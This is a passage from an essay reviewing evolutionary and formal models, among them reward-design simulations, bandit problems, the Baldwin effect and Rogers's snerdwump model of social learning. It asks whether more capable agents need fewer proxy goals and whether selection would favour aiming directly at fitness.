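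This objection suggests that aiming at fitness might have an advantage, because an agent that could work out what would raise its fitness in each environment would not need a separate inherited response for every one. A mind might be able to do this, although bacteria cannot. Sotala is right that selection does not automatically produce a desire for fitness, but such a desire, like any other inherited trait, would tend to spread if the people who had it left more descendants.

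A commenter in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* argues that human genes have made a great many copies of themselves "without any need whatsoever" to give people that goal. This is true, but it shows only that the goal is unnecessary, and selection can favour an unnecessary trait. Animals reproduced before eyes evolved, for example, and eyes still gave their owners an advantage.

### Small steps

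Selection can favour a desire for fitness only if some individuals already have it in a form their offspring can inherit. New designs begin with mutations or new combinations of genes. Large random changes to a working body usually damage it, so complicated designs tend to evolve through many small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least not very harmful. Eyes could evolve this way because even a patch of skin that distinguishes light from dark is useful, and each improvement makes it slightly more useful. Tooby and Cosmides report that eyes have evolved independently more than 40 times.

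Selection may not have favoured a desire for fitness at first. Suppose a mutation made an early human care slightly about how many descendants she would have in a hundred years. If she had little idea of what affected that number, the desire would have been useless, or might have led her to act on a harmful theory about it. The desire would have become more useful as people understood the world better. That understanding could have evolved for other reasons, such as helping people hunt and deal with rivals, so their early ignorance might only have delayed the desire.

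It is also unclear how genes could attach a desire to the idea of fitness. Sugar binds to receptors on the tongue that nerves connect to the brain, so genes can prepare a child to like sugar before she has tasted any. No sense organ responds to fitness. People have to learn the idea, and each person's brain might represent it differently. It is much easier to see how genes could make people like the faces and smell of babies, which people have encountered in every generation.

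In comments on his post, Sotala points out that human motives already differ in how directly they relate to reproduction. A wish to create great art is quite indirect, while a wish for surviving offspring is direct and competes with all the others. Selection could therefore bring people's aims closer to fitness by strengthening the wish for offspring, without attaching a desire to a new, abstract idea.

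### When aiming at fitness would win

Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, point out that selection can favour a trait that is not useful in every situation, as long as its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They expect organisms to be well adapted to situations that were common and important, and poorly adapted to those that were rare and unimportant. Evolved motives should therefore already work well in most of the situations that mattered to our ancestors. A desire for fitness could improve on these motives most in unfamiliar situations, but those may have been too rare for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

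Suppose a woman faces 1,000 important decisions in her life and her evolved motives lead her to make mistakes in 20 of them. Her neighbour instead calculates how each decision will affect her own fitness. The neighbour avoids those 20 mistakes but makes 50 others through false beliefs and bad reasoning. If every mistake reduces fitness equally, the neighbour will have fewer descendants on average, even if the calculating itself does not reduce her fitness. Now suppose their surroundings change, so that the same evolved motives lead to 200 mistakes, while the neighbour still makes 50. The neighbour will now have more descendants on average, unless the calculating itself reduces her fitness by at least as much as 150 mistakes would.

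More generally, aiming at fitness leads to more descendants if

n·k·(q − e) > c.

Here n is the number of decisions, k is the average number of descendants lost through a mistake, q is the proportion of decisions in which evolved motives lead to a mistake, e is the proportion in which calculation does, and c is the cost of calculating, also measured in descendants. Selection would favour aiming at fitness under these conditions:

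- Agents understand causes and effects well enough to make fewer mistakes than their evolved motives would, which keeps e low.
- Their surroundings change too fast for selection to adjust those motives, which makes q high, but slowly enough for agents to learn what now works.
- They can think quickly and without using much energy, which keeps c low.
- They differ in how strongly they aim at fitness, and their offspring tend to inherit the difference.

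The last condition, that the goal be inherited, can fail even when the goal is useful. A man who wants descendants only because he happened to read a biology book may have 50 children, but they need not share that goal.

Our ancestors probably met these conditions only in part. They could reason well about hunting and about other people, but knew little about infection or inherited disease. Someone who aims at fitness today is in a better position. Medical research has revealed effects that no individual could have found alone, and contraception has weakened the connection between sex and children, making sexual desire a less reliable guide to reproduction.

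Even if aiming at fitness now has a large advantage, selection has had little time to act on it. Suppose that in 1859 one person in 1,000 had inherited a tendency to aim at fitness, and that it gave its bearers 20 per cent more descendants in every generation. Fewer than 4 people in 1,000 would have it today, and the tendency would take about 1,900 years from its start to reach 999 in 1,000. We therefore cannot infer much from today's population about where selection would eventually lead.

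A desire for fitness would also have to compete with better proxy goals. If contraception makes sexual desire a poor guide to reproduction, a stronger desire for babies could correct much of the problem without any calculation, and selection would only have to strengthen a motive that many people already have. A woman who has five children because she adores babies leaves as many descendants as one who has five equally healthy children because she calculated that this was best for her fitness. Fertility data would be needed to show whether selection is now strengthening the desire for children.

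## Formal models of when a better reasoner needs fewer proxy goals

An agent can want fitness and also have proxy goals. Economists and computer scientists have built models of how strong those proxy goals should be. The researchers fix how well an agent can learn and reason, and work out which goals would give it the highest fitness. They can then make the agent more capable and check whether its proxy goals become less useful.

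### Counting meals instead of children

Economists describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) asks how animals could have evolved one. He uses a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and can learn how often each one pays out only by playing it.

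Robson shows that a forager choosing between two unfamiliar valleys can adapt quickly, whatever her chances in each, if her utility for an outcome reflects the average number of offspring it would lead to. She can use this utility in a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves the converse. If a rule is best for fitness whatever the chances are, anyone who follows it behaves as if they had this utility function.

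A forager can inherit her desire for food but has to learn where to find it. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) uses this difference to explain why we want food for its own sake.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The owner cannot see everything the manager sees, so she gives him a contract that makes him want profits and leaves the daily decisions to him. Selection has no intentions, but it can produce a similar division of labour. Suppose a forager needs several kinds of food and can look for each in several places. If her chances of finding food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed where she goes and how long she stays. But fish, for example, may leave one pool and appear in another within a few years.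 She does better if she inherits tastes that reflect what each combination of foods contributes to reproduction, and works out for herself where to find the food.

If she wanted only offspring, she would have to learn from her own few children. A 1 per cent difference, like the one between the river and the spring, would be far too small for her to detect in this way, and Robson and Robalino use a small example to show that even a large difference can mislead her. Option A leads to one child with probability 1/3 and two children with probability 2/3. Option B has these probabilities the other way round, so A is better on average, with 5/3 children against 4/3. A woman who doesn't know this tries each option once and then commits herself to whichever produced more children, or tosses a coin if they produced the same number. She commits herself to A with probability

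(2/3 × 2/3) + ½ × (2 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2/3.

Someone who has inherited a preference for A chooses it every time.

More intelligence would not solve her problem. Given only one trial of each option, even the best statistician would be right two times in three, because the trials don't contain enough information to do better. She needs other people's results, or a goal whose results she can observe more often than children, such as food, which lets her learn from every meal. Greater capability therefore makes proxy goals less useful only if it includes knowing more about the world as well as reasoning better.

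### The best taste for an imperfect judge

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask directly how an agent's wants should depend on how well it understands the world. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. An agent comes across an opportunity, such as some food with a jealous rival nearby, and either takes it or leaves it. The agent survives to reproduce with probability p if it takes the food and q if it does not. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next.
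2. The agent cannot observe p or q, but it receives a signal about each. The rival's size might be a signal about p, and a recent drought a signal about q.
3. It turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other.
4. It gives success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. It also gets a utility of y from taking the food, whatever happens afterwards. If y is positive, the agent likes food for its own sake.
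5. Selection favours the value of y that gives the highest chance of success, given the agent's rule for making estimates.

Let Δ = p − q be the real benefit of taking the food, and let δ be the agent's estimate of that benefit. The agent takes the food whenever δ + y is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that the real benefit does not tend to fall as the estimate rises, and prove that the best value of y satisfies

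E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

The left-hand side is the average real benefit when the agent's estimate is exactly −y. The agent is then undecided, because its liking for food exactly balances its estimate of the harm. So its liking should be just strong enough that, when it is undecided, taking the food and leaving it are equally good on average.

An agent that interprets its signals perfectly meets this condition with y = 0. When it thinks the two choices are equally good, they are, so a liking for food would only bias it. Such an agent does best if it values only success. If an agent interprets its signals imperfectly, some liking or dislike of food will almost always improve its choices.

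One of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples shows how much a taste can help. Suppose a man can judge perfectly how likely he is to survive if he eats, and this chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If he doesn't eat, his chance is always one third, but he doesn't know that. He has only an uninformative impression of it, also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He trusts this impression as much as his accurate judgment, so he sometimes turns down food because he wrongly feels that he will be fine without it.

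The best liking for food in this case is y = 1/3. It raises his chance of survival from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent, whereas knowing the true figure of one third would raise it to 55.6 per cent. The liking recovers nearly half of the survival chance he loses through ignorance. But if he learned the true figure and kept the liking, he would eat on every occasion, however dangerous, and his chance would fall back to 50 per cent.

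The third assumption matters most. If the man could use a separate rule for each signal, he could learn to ignore the worthless signal and would not need the taste. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that nobody uses a single rule for everything, but they argue that any brain's rules are crude compared with the variety of situations it faces. They also show that improving the shared rule would not generally remove the need for tastes.

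Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection would correct the man's choices by changing his tastes rather than his beliefs because tastes are much easier to change. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whoever makes the better choices, however complicated the chemistry is. For people to be born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on the body, their brains would have to differ in a great many ways at once.

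### When better judgement weakens a taste

In this model, how strong a taste should be depends on the mistakes it corrects rather than on how important its object is. Courtship is important for reproduction, but an agent that wants sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship for its own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from people's desire for sex that we are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits.

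The simplest version of the relationship between judgement and taste is a straight line. Suppose that when the agent's estimate of the benefit is δ, the real benefit is on average a + bδ. Here a is the average real benefit when the agent thinks that the choices are equally good, and b measures how closely its estimates follow reality. The best taste is then

y = a/b.

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the best value of y is 0.2. If b falls to 0.1, the best value of y rises to 1, and the agent should almost never let its own opinion stop it. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds. We are unlikely to have good evidence that it would be wise to put it off for longer.

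Partial knowledge may weaken a taste without removing it. Suppose the man's chance of surviving without food is one sixth, and his impression of it is still worthless. His estimate of his chance if he eats is now correct a fraction γ of the time and random otherwise. If γ is less than two thirds, he should always eat. Above that, the best liking is 2/(3γ), which is 0.83 when he is right 80 per cent of the time and 0.67 when he is always right. It can't fall below 0.67 because he still has no idea what will happen if he doesn't eat.

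Samuelson and Swinkels point out that better information does not always call for a weaker taste. One reason is that two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a man overestimates his chance of survival by 0.1 whether he eats a strange root or goes hungry. He still makes the right choice, because only the difference between the two estimates matters. If a healer then teaches him how dangerous the root is, he will still underestimate the danger of hunger, and will turn the root down too often unless he gains a liking for it of 0.1, a proxy goal he did not need before. The model supports the claim that complete understanding makes proxies unnecessary, but not the claim that every improvement in understanding reduces the need for them.

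An agent also knows more about some subjects than others. Hunters can learn where the herds are going this year, but even from a long run of good years they can learn little about whether next year will bring a famine. They should therefore trust their own judgement about whether to go hunting more than their judgement about whether to eat. Samuelson and Swinkels give a numerical example in which the best bonus for eating meat is 1/8 when the agent has to hunt for it and 3/8 when the meat is in front of him. They think this may be why people find cashews harder to resist in a bowl on the table than in the cupboard.

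The ability to learn can make a fear less useful too, but only if the danger comes with some warning. Suppose each trip through a swamp full of snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise nothing happens. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but almost everyone who eats it survives and learns not to eat another. Someone who crosses the swamp gets no warning before the fatal bite, and after 700 crossings he has about an even chance of being dead. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why many people fear snakes even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless, while few people fear mushrooms.

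### Searching for the best reward

Samuelson and Swinkels's agent makes one decision and never learns. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, study agents that learn throughout their lives. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. The reward function is the learner's standard of success, and determines how much reward each outcome brings. Singh and colleagues define the best reward function as the one that leads a given learner to the highest average fitness:

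r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼_{M∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r),M⟩} [F(h)].

- A is the learner, including its way of learning, its memory and the length of its life.
- r is a reward function, R is the set of all the reward functions the learner could have, and r* is the best of them.
- M is an environment, and P is the probability distribution over environments.
- h is the history of everything the learner observes and does during its life. Chance affects what happens, so ⟨A(r), M⟩ stands for the distribution of possible histories when A lives in M and learns from r.
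- F(h) is the fitness that results from that history.
- 𝔼 means the average, and "arg max" means the choice of r that makes the average fitness as high as possible.

To estimate this average, a researcher gives the learner a reward function, simulates its life in many randomly chosen environments, and averages its fitness. The researcher then repeats this with other reward functions and compares the results.

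The candidate reward functions include one that directly measures fitness, such as one point for each birth. By definition, the best candidate does at least as well as that one, so the simulations are useful mainly for showing how large the difference is and what the better rewards are like.

In the hungry-thirsty simulation, the learner lives on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions differ between environments. Eating relieves the learner's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking doesn't add fitness directly, but a thirsty learner cannot eat, and thirst returns about ten steps after a drink on average, so the learner has to keep going back to the water.

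Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions. Each gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst, and each learner lived for 75,000 steps. The best reward they found differed from a simple measure of fitness:

| State of the learner | Reward that simply measures fitness | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
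| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The learner was hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows mattered most. The best reward made being thirsty 0.04 worse than not being thirsty, although thirst did not reduce fitness. Using the simple measure of fitness as the reward worked very poorly. Singh and colleagues also tried fitness-based rewards with a penalty for hunger, which encourages a learner to explore. These did better, but every reward function that beat the best of them also penalised thirst.

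The penalty had to be about the right size, because learners given too large a reward for not being thirsty kept drinking and did not eat enough. Even the best reward did not specify where the water was, so each learner had to find its own route between the two corners, much as Robson's forager learns which valley has more food.

In a second simulation, food was inside boxes, and in one version no food appeared for the first half of the learner's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Learners with this reward opened empty boxes during the first half of their lives, so they had already learned how to get food when it appeared.

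Learners gained from the extra rewards because their lives were short compared with the time they needed to learn. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, note that a learner rewarded only for fitness would eventually find the behaviour that maximises it, given enough time, an unchanging environment and a suitable learning method. Even then, its lifetime fitness would depend heavily on how quickly it learned.

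Proxy rewards helped in these simulations even though the simulations make it unusually easy to learn from fitness. The learner can tell immediately when it has eaten, whereas an animal's real fitness takes longer than its lifetime to become clear, as *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* points out. But the learners were very simple, so their need for proxies may be weak evidence about a creature that can reason about why water matters.

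### How far ahead a planner looks

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the learner's abilities as well as its rewards. They wrote about engineers designing artificial agents, but the problem has the same form, with the designer's goal in place of fitness. They simulated a bird on a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is always at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

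The bird plans by working out the consequences of its actions a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm is never more than eight steps away. Sorg and colleagues rewarded some birds only for eating. For other birds, they searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same place. The second reward works like curiosity, because it sends the bird to places it has not visited for a while.

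Birds that did not plan moved at random, so their rewards made no difference. Birds that could look at least eight steps ahead gained nothing from the second reward, because they could already plan a route to the worm from anywhere. The second reward helped birds between these extremes, in some cases as much as looking two steps further ahead would have.

In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could not see the worm until it reached it and did not remember which corridors it had just checked. Birds rewarded only for eating did far worse than birds that moved at random. They caught fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps on average, because they kept expecting worms where they had found them before, while a random bird caught one about every 167 steps. Adding curiosity made up for much of the poor memory, and a bird with the best combination of rewards caught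 a worm about every 13 steps. A bird that kept track of where it had looked, and was rewarded only for eating, caught one about every 9 steps.

The best proxy also depends on what the agent cannot do. In a different grid, the shortest route to the worm went through a dark room where the bird could not tell two squares apart. Birds that wanted only worms kept walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions had been wrong. Birds with this reward took the longer way round and caught over six times as many worms.

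Sorg and colleagues conjecture that separate rewards become less useful as an agent's limits disappear. Their experiments support this without proving it.

We can see how the conjecture works in a simpler case. A creature enters a valley, where it must choose between two paths and can't turn back. The left path leads immediately to enough food for one offspring. The right path passes through greenery and then, after four steps, reaches a spring. In 80 per cent of valleys the spring still has water, and the creature can raise five offspring there. In the other 20 per cent the spring is dry and the creature raises none, although the greenery looks the same.

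The creature looks a certain number of steps ahead, adds up the value of everything it will find on each path within that distance, and takes the path with the higher total. It chooses at random if the totals are equal. Each offspring has a value of 1. Some creatures also like greenery and give it a value of 2. Their average numbers of offspring are as follows:

| How far the creature looks ahead | Wants only offspring | Also likes greenery |
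|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two steps | 1 | 4 |
| Four steps | 4.2 | 4 |

A creature that looks two steps ahead and wants only offspring can see food on the left and nothing of value on the right, so it always goes left and does worse than a creature that chooses at random. If it likes greenery, it always goes right and averages 0.8 × 5 = 4 offspring.

A creature that looks four steps ahead can see whether the spring has water. If it wants only offspring, it goes right in 80 per cent of valleys and left in the rest, averaging 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 offspring. If it also likes greenery, it goes right even when it sees that the spring is dry, because greenery is worth 2 to it and the food on the left only 1. It then averages 0.2 fewer offspring than it would without the taste for greenery, which gave the short-sighted creature three extra.

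### What happens to tastes that are no longer useful

These models partly support the argument from intelligence. An agent that understands its world well enough gains nothing from valuing food or greenery for their own sake, and may do worse if it does. But the models compare different designs, so they do not show that an agent loses its proxy goals when it becomes more capable. A short-sighted creature that learns to look four steps ahead will still like greenery, and will walk past the last food in the valley knowing that the spring is dry.

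The taste can disappear from the population only if some far-sighted creatures lack it and their offspring inherit that lack. These creatures have a 5 per cent advantage, since 4.2 is 5 per cent more than 4. Under the simple model of selection at the start, they will take about 280 generations to go from 1 in 1,000 of the population to 999 in 1,000. The taste may remain if no such variant arises or if the valleys change first.

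Selection may also weaken the taste without removing it. A far-sighted creature that gives greenery a value of 0.5 makes the same choices as one that gives it no value, because 0.5 never outweighs the food on the left. Once the value falls below 1, selection has no further effect on it, and the population could go on liking greenery indefinitely.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, even a small taste changes some decisions, but only those that make little difference to survival. For the man who knows exactly how likely he is to survive with food and without it, a leftover taste of 0.1 lowers his overall probability of survival by about 0.9 per cent of its value, and a taste of 0.01 lowers it by about 0.009 per cent. Making the taste ten times weaker makes selection against it a hundred times weaker, so once the taste is weak enough, chance will matter more than selection.

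*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes a method that uses an artificial agent's experience to improve its reward function during its lifetime, so engineers don't have to wait for new generations. This is possible because the designers have their own measure of success to compare the agent's behaviour with. An animal has no such measure of its fitness, although a person who wanted descendants could try something similar by practising new habits.

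All these models also assume that selection can give an agent a desire for success itself, and cover only which other desires it should have. If genes cannot make an agent desire something as abstract as fitness, selection has to rely on proxies however intelligent the agent becomes.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that because people value so many intermediate things, they must process information imperfectly. This inference is reasonable for our ancestors, whose mistakes shaped those tastes, but less secure for people today, because someone who now understands nutrition perfectly would still have inherited a taste for sugar.

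## Selection pressures on learners and on culture

In the models of proxy goals, an agent's ability to learn is fixed. But this ability varies and offspring can inherit it, so selection acts on it too. If selection pushed learners towards having fitness as a goal, that would support the argument from intelligence.

### When learning pays

Learning takes a lot of energy and time. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a five-year-old's brain uses about two fifths of the energy the child needs each day. Children in foraging societies usually eat more than they produce until their late teens, so adults have to feed them for years while they learn. Learners also make mistakes. Rogers (1988) points out in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* that rats have spread over much of the world because they try unfamiliar foods, but some of them eat poison.

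An inherited preference avoids most of these drawbacks, but it can become wrong when conditions change. A simple model shows how often conditions must change for selection to favour learning. Suppose a red root and a white root grow in a valley. One is nourishing and the other mildly poisonous, and they swap every N years because a fungus moves from one to the other. People who always eat the wrong root have 10 per cent fewer children. After a swap, an inherited preference for the right root takes about 1,000 years to become common. A learner feels ill after eating the wrong root and takes one year to find out which is safe. The ability to learn lowers a person's fitness by 1 per cent.

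If the roots swap rarely, people with an inherited preference are wrong for a fraction 1,000/N of the time, and learners for a fraction 1/N. Learning then pays if

10 × (1,000 − 1)/N > 1,

which means that N has to be less than about 10,000 years. If the roots swap too often for selection to keep up, an inherited preference is wrong about half the time. Learning then pays if

10 × (½ − 1/N) > 1,

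which means that N has to be more than 2.5 years.

Learning is therefore worthwhile if the roots swap at intervals of between 2.5 and 10,000 years. What people learn goes out of date too soon if the intervals are shorter, and an inherited preference is right often enough if they are longer. If learning carried a penalty of more than 5 per cent, it would never be worthwhile, because someone could be right half the time by always picking the same colour.

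### How learning can guide evolution

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can affect which genes spread, even though children do not inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Suppose some birds learn to open a new kind of nut. Chicks that happen to peck in roughly the right way from birth learn sooner and eat more, so their genes spread. After many generations, chicks may open the nuts with hardly any practice.

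The computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated it with a simulation:

1. Each organism has 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. A gene marked 1 makes the connection, a gene marked 0 leaves it out, and a gene marked ? provides a switch that the organism can set during its life.
2. There are 1,000 organisms. At the start, each gene has a 25 per cent chance of being 1, a 25 per cent chance of being 0 and a 50 per cent chance of being ?.
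3. Only a network with all 20 connections is useful. A network with 19 is no better than one with none.
4. Each organism has 1,000 learning trials. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and it stops if it finds the useful network.
5. Its fitness is 1 + 19n/1,000, where n is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1.
6. Organisms become parents in proportion to their fitness, and each offspring combines the genes of two parents.

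Without switches, a random organism's chance of having the useful network would be 1 in 1,048,576, and selection could not favour organisms that came close. With switches, an organism can succeed if it has no 0s, and about 3 in 1,000 have none at the start. A typical one has 13 switches, which can be set in 8,192 ways, so it has about an 11 per cent chance of success in 1,000 trials. If it succeeds halfway through its life, it is about ten times as likely to become a parent as an organism that fails.

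Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports that the 0s are gone after about 20 generations. Hinton and Nowlan never solved the problem by evolution without learning. Mills and Watson, in *Genetic Assimilation and Canalisation in The Baldwin Effect*, ran that version 30 times, and it took more than 3,000 generations on average to find the solution.

Hinton and Nowlan compare evolution aided by learning to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close. They chose an extreme case and admit that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if ordinary evolution already proceeds by small useful steps. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the simulation showed how easily selection favours the ability to learn, not that learned behaviour becomes innate.

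In a footnote, Hinton and Nowlan point out that an organism has to recognise the useful network when it finds it, or it would keep changing its switches. The ability to recognise success therefore has to come before the Baldwin effect. They add that some innate features of an organism may once have been goals its ancestors had to reach by learning. Mills and Watson show that the effect can occur even when an organism can't recognise success, if it varies at random and its fitness is the average over all its trials. But such an organism isn't really learning, because it gets no better with experience.

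### How learning can hide genetic differences

Learning can also weaken selection. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism with ten switches and no 0s has an average fitness of about 7.9. Fixing one switch correctly raises this by nearly half, to about 11.6. But an organism with only one switch finds the right setting after about two trials, so fixing that switch raises its fitness by at most 0.2 per cent. So selection for innate connections becomes very weak once learning is quick. In Houghton's account, about 45 per cent of the genes are still switches after the 0s have gone, and this does not seem to change afterwards.

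Suppose one child is born with a dislike of a poisonous berry, while her brother learns to avoid it the first time their mother shouts at him. They are equally safe from then on, so selection would barely favour the inborn dislike over the learned one.

*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* finds that an intermediate amount of learning speeds up genetic change the most. With too little learning, organisms that are nearly right gain nothing from it, and with too much, organisms that start in very different places all end up doing equally well.

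Selection may favour better learning over better instincts. Federici argues that once learning is under way, individuals good at acquiring a behaviour can do better than those born closer to having it, and that this can block the Baldwin effect even if learning carries a fitness penalty.

Learning could also weaken selection between goals. If a woman who wants descendants and a woman who simply loves her children both learn from a midwife to boil their babies' water, the difference between their goals has less effect on how many of their children survive.

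### When the standard of success evolves too

The examples of the red and white roots and Hinton and Nowlan's useful network both use a fixed criterion for success. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let that criterion evolve too, to find out whether organisms could learn if natural selection was the only feedback from outside.

Their simulated organisms lived among plants they could eat and carnivores that could eat them. Each organism inherited two neural networks: an *action network*, which selected its actions, and an *evaluation network*, which rated its situation. If the rating improved after an action, the organism became more likely to repeat that action in similar circumstances. Learning changed the action network during life, but the evaluation network stayed as it was at birth. The organisms received no outside signal that plants were good,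 so one that inherited an evaluation network favouring carnivores would learn to approach them.

Populations that could both evolve and learn survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that could only evolve or only learn. Rewards in this simulation evolved through births and deaths, whereas Singh and colleagues used a computer to search for the best ones.

Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for much longer. At first, the genes for evaluating plants changed more slowly than the genes for acting on them, which suggests that selection was preserving a taste for plants. Later the evaluation genes changed faster, as we would expect if organisms had started to approach plants from birth, because it would then matter less whether they found plants rewarding. Selection can therefore stop maintaining a proxy goal even when what it targets is as important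 as ever.

### Cheap copying

People learn much of what they know from one another. Rogers's 1988 paper showed that this copying does not necessarily help a population, even though it lets everyone use one person's discovery without repeating the work.

Rogers imagines an animal called a snerdwump. Its environment has two possible states and it has two possible behaviours, one suited to each state. The right behaviour adds b to its basic fitness w, and the wrong one subtracts b, so a snerdwump that guesses has an average fitness of w. In each generation there is a probability u that something disturbs the environment, after which the two states are equally likely. Some snerdwumps study the environment for themselves. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort costs them bc, so their fitness is

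w + b(1 − c).

Other snerdwumps copy a random member of the previous generation, which we can assume costs nothing. That snerdwump may itself have copied another, but every chain of copying leads back to one that studied the environment. If p is the proportion of copiers, the probability that the chain is τ generations long is p^(τ−1)(1 − p). The information is still good if nothing has disturbed the environment since, which has a probability of (1 − u)^τ. Otherwise, it is no better than a guess. Adding up all possible lengths gives copiers an average fitness of

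w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

Suppose studying takes away half the benefit (c = 0.5) and the environment has a 20 per cent chance of being disturbed each generation (u = 0.2). The table shows how much better each group does than guessing, as a multiple of b.

| Proportion of copiers | Snerdwumps that study | Copiers | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
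| 45 per cent | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 75 per cent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 per cent | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The first copiers do very well, because nearly everyone they copy has studied the environment recently. As copying spreads, information passes through more copiers and more of it is out of date. When 75 per cent of the population are copiers, they do no better than the rest, so copying stops spreading. As *Does Culture Evolve?* notes, the population's average fitness rises while copying is rare and then falls back to where it started.

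Every snerdwump behaved correctly when they all studied the environment, but now that some copy instead, only about 81 per cent do. Their mistakes lower the population's fitness by exactly as much as the reduced studying raises it, so the population is no fitter than before, even though selection favoured copying at every step.

The conclusion does not depend on these numbers. If copying does not itself reduce fitness, copiers can spread whenever u is less than c, and they always spread until they lose their advantage. But if the environment changes slowly enough, selection favours an inherited behaviour over both kinds of learning, and the model no longer applies.

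Rogers infers that evolutionary models that ignore culture should predict some behaviours better than others. The Aché, foragers in Paraguay, choose their prey much as such a model predicts. The available food may change too quickly for tradition to be a good guide, so they have to judge for themselves. Hunting techniques go out of date more slowly and are hard to discover alone, so people probably copy them, and the models should predict them less well. Rogers is cautious about this because the snerdwump model is so simple.

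### Copying selectively

Rogers thought that human culture clearly helps people survive, and that his model must leave out whatever makes it useful. The snerdwumps in his model copy at random, never check what they have copied and never improve it.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, study individuals that copy first and then learn for themselves if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose that all snerdwumps do this, with the same numbers as before. The previous generation behaved correctly, and the environment has changed state with a probability of 10 per cent, since half of all disturbances leave it as it was. Nine tenths of the snerdwumps therefore copy the right behaviour, and only one tenth have to pay for studying. Even if checking costs everyone a tenth of b, they do better than guessing by

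1 − 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85,

compared with 0.50 for the original population.

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes three ways social learning can raise a population's average fitness. One is that people can rely on their own observations when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. For example, a hunter who happens to see what a wounded bear's tracks look like can use that knowledge, and hunters who haven't seen any can learn from him.

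People can also make small improvements to what they have copied. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course whenever he put down his paddle to aim. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European rudders. The plate worked badly, but younger hunters copied it. They were embarrassed by their crude versions, so they hid them under the waterline and found that this kept the kayak steady. Over the next 50 years, hunters made further improvements.

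Finally, people can copy whoever is most successful. A boy whose uncle's bow shoots further than his own might copy its thickness, its shape and the way the uncle attaches the sinew. Even if only the sinew makes a difference, the boy ends up with a better bow without understanding why.

All of these methods still need a standard of success. The boy has to prefer bows that shoot further, and the critical snerdwump has to notice when its behaviour isn't working.

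### Practices that lower fitness

Copying is most valuable when people cannot work out for themselves whether a practice is useful, but this is also when they are least able to reject a harmful one. Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, argue that this trade-off is unavoidable. A young Aleut can try one or two changes to his father's kayak, but he can't test every choice of frame, skin and stitching, so he does best by copying nearly everything. If his elders are wrong about witchcraft or the cause of a disease, he will probably copy their mistakes too.

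Experiments suggest that children readily copy actions they don't understand. When an adult opens a puzzle box using obviously unnecessary steps, children repeat all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. Skipping steps is more efficient with the box, but it would be dangerous with a recipe in which a step that looks pointless removes a poison.

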